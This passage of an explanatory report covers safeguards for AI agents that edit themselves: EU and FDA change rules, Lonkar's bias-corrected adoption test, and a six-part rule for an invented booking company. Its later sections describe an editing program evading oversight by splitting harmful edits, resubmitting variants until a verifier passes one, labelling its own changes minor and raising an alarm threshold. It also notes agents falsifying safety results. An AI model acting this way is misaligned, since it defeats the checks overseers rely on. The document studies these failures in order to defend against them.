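Both provisions survived the amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amendments replace only the third paragraph of Article 43 and leave the definition of a substantial modification unchanged. The main duties for high-risk systems apply later than first planned, from 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). In June 2026 the European Commission was still preparing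 guidelines on what counts as a substantial modification.

The two systems differ in who checks the limits. The FDA reviews a manufacturer's plan, whereas the EU lets providers of most high-risk systems outside regulated products do their own assessment, with no outside body. A company that sells recruitment software can therefore set limits for its own future changes and rely on them. A very broad plan would exempt almost any later change, and CERRE, a research centre whose members include Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, notes that providers have a strategic choice about how broadly to define the initial assessment.

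Even a sensible plan can miss effects on other systems. CERRE gives the example of a hospital where one vendor's software scores patients' risk before surgery. A second system uses the scores to advise on anaesthetic doses, and a third uses them to set how readily it raises an alarm on the ward. The first vendor then recalibrates its model under a plan declared in advance, making the scores more accurate for elderly patients. But the other vendors validated their systems on the old scores, so the ward alarm may get worse even though nobody has changed it. Restoring the old model would bring back the old scores, but it wouldn't help a patient whose alarm had already failed to sound.

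IT departments have a less formal version of the same idea. ITIL, a widely used set of practices for managing IT services, calls a change "standard" if it is low-risk, well understood and documented, and someone has authorised the procedure in advance. A typical example is replacing a faulty laptop with an identical one. Sysart, a guide to compliance with the AI Act, borrows the term for AI updates that stay within the limits documented in the conformity assessment. Being easy to undo helps to make a change low-risk, but a technician can't treat an unfamiliar change as standard just because a backup exists.

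In all three cases, someone examines a kind of change before anyone makes it, and reversibility is at most one of the reasons for accepting it. Neither law is likely to cover the invented company's booking agents, so the company would have to write its own rule. A program writes each night's edit from that day's conversations, so the company can't describe the edits in advance, but it can specify which files the program may alter, which tests an edit must pass and how many customers it may affect on the first day.

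### The case for approving every change

Some scientists would reject such a rule for AI systems that improve themselves. In 2024 the International Dialogues on AI Safety, whose participants included Turing Award winners, called for a red line against AI systems improving themselves or other AI systems without explicit human approval and assistance.

*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) describes how AI agents that do most of a developer's research could plant dangerous knowledge in training data, falsify the results of safety experiments, or fail to report harmful behaviour by another model they are supposed to be judging. A saved copy gives little protection against such sabotage, because nobody restores an earlier version until they suspect a problem. If the sabotage began early enough, the saved copies would contain it too.

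Clymer and colleagues propose two thresholds by which developers should have safeguards in place:

| Threshold | Definition | What developers should do by then |
|---|---|---|
| Agents automate most internal research and engineering | A developer would lose more productivity by giving up its agents than by laying off half its software engineers and researchers | Understand the safety-critical details of how their systems are trained and tested; detect agents that seriously misuse computing power |
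| Agents can rapidly improve dangerous capabilities | With a handful of people and less than 100 times the computing power of a leading developer's training, agents could quickly (within a year, for example) reach capabilities that could kill tens of millions or disrupt key government institutions | Tell their governments quickly about potentially catastrophic risks; prevent people and AI systems from stealing the software |

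They call these thresholds "communication tools, not triggers for action", and none of their four recommendations requires a person to approve each change. They also acknowledge that nobody has settled what would make human approval meaningful. A strict reading of the red line would require a person to examine every improvement, while a looser one might accept a person's explicit approval of the limits within which a system may change.

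One objection to requiring approval for every edit is that approval becomes a formality. If one employee of the example company spent an eight-hour day reviewing a night's 300 edits, each edit would get 96 seconds. If 5% of the edits were bad, an employee who approved all 300 without reading them would still be right 285 times and would have little reason to start reading them. The company might then check its automated tests less closely because someone had approved every edit.

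But the fact that one person can't properly review 300 edits a day doesn't make the edits safe without review, and the company could make fewer of them. For a developer whose agents are improving the next generation of AI research agents, slowing down until people can keep up seems right, because a mistake could make later ones impossible to correct. The same delay is much harder to justify for the wording of a hotel agent's greeting. The red line is therefore most persuasive for changes that make a system better at AI research or weaken people's control over it. For routine edits, a person's time is better spent setting the limits and checking that they work.

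### Requiring evidence before a change stays

Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes a statistical version of such limits. A program may suggest any change to an agent, but the proposed version must then stay fixed while a separate process tests it on new cases. The agent can adopt the change only if the evidence shows that:

- it improves at least one main objective by a minimum amount, δ, compared with the current version;
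- it makes no protected ability worse than in a fixed reference version by more than a tolerance, ε;
- it passes every mandatory check, such as limits on which tools and data the agent may use.

A good average score isn't enough, because the result could be luck or the evaluator could be too generous. Lonkar therefore calculates a cautious estimate of the improvement:

L = d − √(2 ln(1/e) / n) − w − √(8 ln(1/c) / m)

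Here d is the average improvement that the everyday evaluator, such as an AI judge, reports over n test cases. On m further cases, w is the average amount by which the evaluator overstates the improvement compared with a more trusted method, such as a panel of people. The square roots allow for chance in each sample, and e and c are the error probabilities that the operator accepts. A main objective passes if L is at least δ, and a protected ability passes if L is at least −ε.

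Suppose a proposed change lowers performance by 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the evaluator overstates its effect by 0.25 and so reports a gain of 0.15. With 20,000 cases in each sample and e and c at about 0.0076, the allowances for chance are 0.022 and 0.044. Without the correction for the evaluator's overstatement, the estimate is 0.15 − 0.022 = 0.128, which is above a minimum of 0.05, so the operator would adopt a harmful change. With the correction, L is 0.15 − 0.022 − 0.25 − 0.044 = −0.166, and the change fails.

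Lonkar simulated this situation 3,000 times, with ten proposed changes per run, each equally likely to be helpful or harmful. When the evaluator's scores were 0.25 too high, the uncorrected method adopted at least one harmful change in 2,997 runs. About three runs would be expected to contain no harmful changes (3,000 / 2^10 ≈ 2.9), so the method probably failed nearly every time it could have. The corrected method never adopted a harmful change. When the scores were only 0.10 too high, neither method adopted one, because the harmful changes then appeared to make no difference and fell short of the minimum improvement.

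The correction works only if the comparison cases resemble the real ones. In another simulation, the evaluator overstated improvements by 0.25 in the test but by only 0.05 in the comparison sample, and the corrected method adopted a harmful change in all 3,000 runs. The same mismatch could easily occur with an AI agent if an edit made its answers more confident in a way that an AI judge favors. A comparison from before the edit wouldn't reveal the judge's new bias, so Lonkar wants a new comparison for every proposed change.

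That requires a great deal of data. With 5,000 cases in each sample, the corrected method adopted only 53 to 76% of the helpful changes. In Lonkar's planning example, a good chance of adopting a change that beats the minimum by 0.10 requires 16,913 test cases and 67,651 comparison cases for the first test. At one minute per comparison, a person would need more than 1,100 hours, while reading the edit might take ten minutes. The formula is based on conservative assumptions, and other methods could need fewer cases. Even so, the invented company could use this approach only if software could do the trusted scoring, for example by checking whether a booking in the database is correct.

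A change that passes these tests must still go through a trial with limited traffic, tools and permissions before it becomes permanent. The new version must not alter itself during the trial, because it would no longer be the version that passed. Someone needs explicit authority to stop the trial. Lonkar also wants rollback to be a "tested recovery procedure" instead of an informal instruction to bring back the old prompt. The recovery package may have to include tool versions, routing settings and a way to return stored memories to their earlier format. Before the trial begins, the operator should identify actions that nobody can reverse and control them more strictly.

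Lonkar's scheme requires human review for high-impact changes and for cases where the evaluator is uncertain, but not for every low-impact change. The simulations used invented numbers, and Lonkar acknowledges that the scheme still needs a test on a real agent. The simulations are good evidence that a biased evaluator can defeat an automatic rule, but they don't show that the scheme would work at a company.

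### A rule for the invented company

Wang and Qi's rule requires a kept copy and a verifier of measured strength. The evidence on failed restorations, slow detection and accumulated harm gives reason to add four requirements and to make the first one stricter. A change that meets all six could go live without anyone approving it:

| Requirement | The invented company's version |
|---|---|
| Tested restore | In the past month, the engineer on call has undone a change of this kind in a drill within two hours, without losing later good changes. |
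| Limited actions while changed | For the first day, the new version serves one customer in ten and can't commit the company to paying more than £50. |
| Measured verifier | Staff have compared the scoring program's verdicts with their own on recent edits, including some deliberately bad ones, and its strength was above a minimum set beforehand. |
| Deadline for detection | Software checks every conversation for promises outside company policy. If the checks find one, or haven't finished within 20 hours, the old version comes back automatically. |
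| Independent control of saved copies | Neither the agents nor the program that edits them can alter the saved copies, the tests or the alarms. |
| Cap on accumulated change | Edits to an agent stop after 30, or after any protected test score falls 0.03 below that of the last version a person approved, until someone reviews the total difference. |

The first question is whether anyone can restore the old version, because that is quick to check and settles many cases. If nobody can, a person at the company needs to decide on the change, however good the tests look. If any of the six answers is unknown, the platform should hold the change, as Wang and Qi's platform does.

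The limit on actions can't forbid everything irreversible, because a support agent that can't send messages is useless, but it can restrict how many people a fault reaches and how much each mistake costs. For the busy public agent in the earlier example, serving a tenth of customers and undoing any fault within a day would reduce the expected loss from £27.50 to £5.75. An £8 review that catches half of all bad edits would then no longer be worth its cost. Of the remaining loss, £5 comes from the 1% chance that a rollback fails or that nobody carries it out. The automatic return to the old version is meant to reduce that chance, but the company still needs a separate record of payments so that the restored agent doesn't repeat any.

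The verifier's minimum score is the least certain part of the rule, since Wang and Qi couldn't settle on one. Until someone has better figures, the company should treat any minimum as a guess and rely more on the rule's other limits.

Within 20 hours, software can detect that an agent is promising free cancellation, but not a slight fall in the share of customers the agent helps. The cap on accumulated change is meant to limit such slow declines. It works only if the reference version stays fixed, because small losses can add up unnoticed when the company compares each edit only with the previous night's version. With a fixed reference, a series of edits could lower a protected score by at most 0.03, provided the tests measured the scores accurately.

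Eventually the company will want a newer reference. Lonkar requires a separate test for each replacement, with its own tolerance, and shows that the total permitted decline is

ε + ρ₁ + ρ₂ + … + ρ_K

where ε is the tolerance for ordinary changes and each ρ is the tolerance for one replacement of the reference. With ε at 0.03 and five replacements at 0.01 each, an agent could end up 0.08 below the original. The company can decide in advance whether it would accept that. The calculation covers only the abilities that the company tests, on the same kinds of case throughout.

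The cap also makes human review practical. If each agent reaches its 30th edit after a month, ten of the 300 agents come up for review each day. At 20 minutes each, the reviews take three hours and 20 minutes a day, compared with fifty hours to read every edit separately. The reviewer compares the current instructions with the last approved ones, so they see what the edits do together.

### Five changes

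**Adaptation within one session.** Suppose a customer asks for shorter answers and the agent complies until the conversation ends. No verifier examines this change, so it can't meet the rule as written. But the company approved adapting to the conversation when it first released the agent, and its tests should have covered conversations of this kind. The change needs no further approval if the agent's permissions stay the same, it writes nothing that a later session will read, and clearing the session removes the adaptation. Any messages the agent sends or payments it makes still count against its ordinary limits. If the agent saves the preference as a note, the change is lasting and the full rule applies.

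**An agent's edits to its saved instructions** can qualify, because the company can keep the exact old text and a person can later read the total difference. The restore must also cover any notes the agent wrote under the new instructions. The company should exclude certain passages from automatic editing, including cancellation terms, refund limits and instructions on when to involve a person. That exclusion would have kept the false cancellation deadline from going live. Even without it, about four customers would have received the wrong information by noon instead of forty, and the conversation checks should have caught the first wrong answer.

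**A nightly adapter update** is easy to reverse if the invented company keeps the old adapter, but verifying it is a bigger problem. A reviewer can't read an adapter, so the company depends almost entirely on tests. Wang and Qi's platform still requires a person to approve these updates, and the company should do the same until it has measured how well its verifier works on adapter updates, including deliberately bad ones. It should also keep the last adapter that a person approved, because yesterday's may already contain the fault. Updating weekly would give the company more conversations with each version, and so a better chance of noticing a decline.

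**Fine-tuning with no copy kept** fails the first requirement, because nobody can bring back the old weights. The company can usually fix this easily by saving a copy before it starts, since a model with 7 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 14 gigabytes. It might choose not to if the old model has a dangerous ability that the training is meant to remove. In that case, the training should require a person's approval, because nobody will be able to undo it.

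A person should approve any change to the monitoring or the checkpoint store, even if anyone could reverse it in seconds. Suppose a program raises an alarm's threshold from 4% of requests failing to 40% because the alarm keeps interrupting its work. While the alarm is effectively off, the company can't rely on its detection deadline for any other change. A program that shortens how long the company keeps old copies could delete the only good version before an engineer reverses the setting. The rule can't exempt these changes because they weaken the conditions that make other changes safe to exempt.

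### Ways around the rule

A program can evade the rule without intending to. If it earns a reward for every edit that goes live, it may learn that small edits pass more often than large ones. Suppose the company hasn't protected its cancellation terms from automatic editing. On Monday the program tells the agent to give customers the benefit of the doubt. On Tuesday it shortens the section on cancellations and drops the exact number of days. On Wednesday it adds that the agent shouldn't mention fees unless someone asks. By Thursday the agent is telling customers that they can probably cancel for free, although no single edit contained a false statement.

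The cap catches this only if a person reads the total difference or a protected test covers cancellation. The cap must also apply to the whole agent, because with separate caps for instructions, notes and tools, the program could spread one large change across all three. Making the same small edit to every agent is another way to split a change. If each of the 300 agents uses the new version for a tenth of its 100 daily conversations, the edit still reaches 3,000 conversations on the first day. The limit on exposure should therefore apply to similar edits combined.

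Repeated attempts can also get a bad edit past the verifier. If a bad edit has a 5% chance of passing by luck, a program that submits 20 independent variants has a 64% chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64). Lonkar's method allows a smaller chance of error with each attempt, in proportion to 1/j² for attempt j, which keeps the total chance of a false acceptance below a fixed limit. The count never restarts, even after a rejection or a rollback. A company that can't do the statistics could limit the number of attempts each night instead.

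The system could also avoid review by labelling its own changes as minor. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) describes software that prevents this for a narrow class of changes. An agent can propose new policy rules, such as the risk score at which the software notifies a person. A proposal that makes the policy stricter can take effect automatically if it passes the tests, but a person must approve any that makes it looser. The software works out whether a proposal is stricter or looser from the policy itself and ignores what the agent claims. In one demonstration, it automatically lowered the notification threshold from 0.80 to 0.59, so more actions would trigger a notice.

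The agent writes its proposals in a language that has no terms for the tests or the verifier, so it can't propose a change to them. A program also checked all 291 possible states of a simplified model of the software and found none in which an action could bypass the controls. To show that the check could detect faults, the developers broke the model in three ways, and the program found the fault each time. These results cover only the simplified model, not the learned part that rates how risky an action is.

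Making a system stricter doesn't always make it safer. A support agent that refers more questions to staff may leave customers waiting, and a series of automatic changes in that direction could make it useless. Undoing one of those changes counts as loosening the system, so it needs a person's approval even though the original change didn't.

Sorting changes by direction works for numeric settings but usually not for written instructions, because nobody can calculate whether "be more flexible about cancellations" is stricter than the instruction it replaces. Lonkar allows an AI classifier to help sort changes, but not to be the only safeguard against an unacceptable one. For free text, the safer default is to treat a change as high-impact unless it clearly belongs to a kind that a person has already exempted. The platform should also check what a change altered instead of relying on the agent's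 description.

People can misclassify changes too. In another of CERRE's examples, a retailer's HR department uses a vendor's settings page to change how its recruitment software ranks candidates and to lower the score needed for the shortlist. This looks like routine configuration because nobody alters the code or the training data, but it may change who gets interviews. A manager under pressure to release edits faster also has a reason to call a change routine. The company should therefore classify changes by what they could do to customers, and give control of the list of exempt changes to someone whose targets don't depend on how many edits go live.
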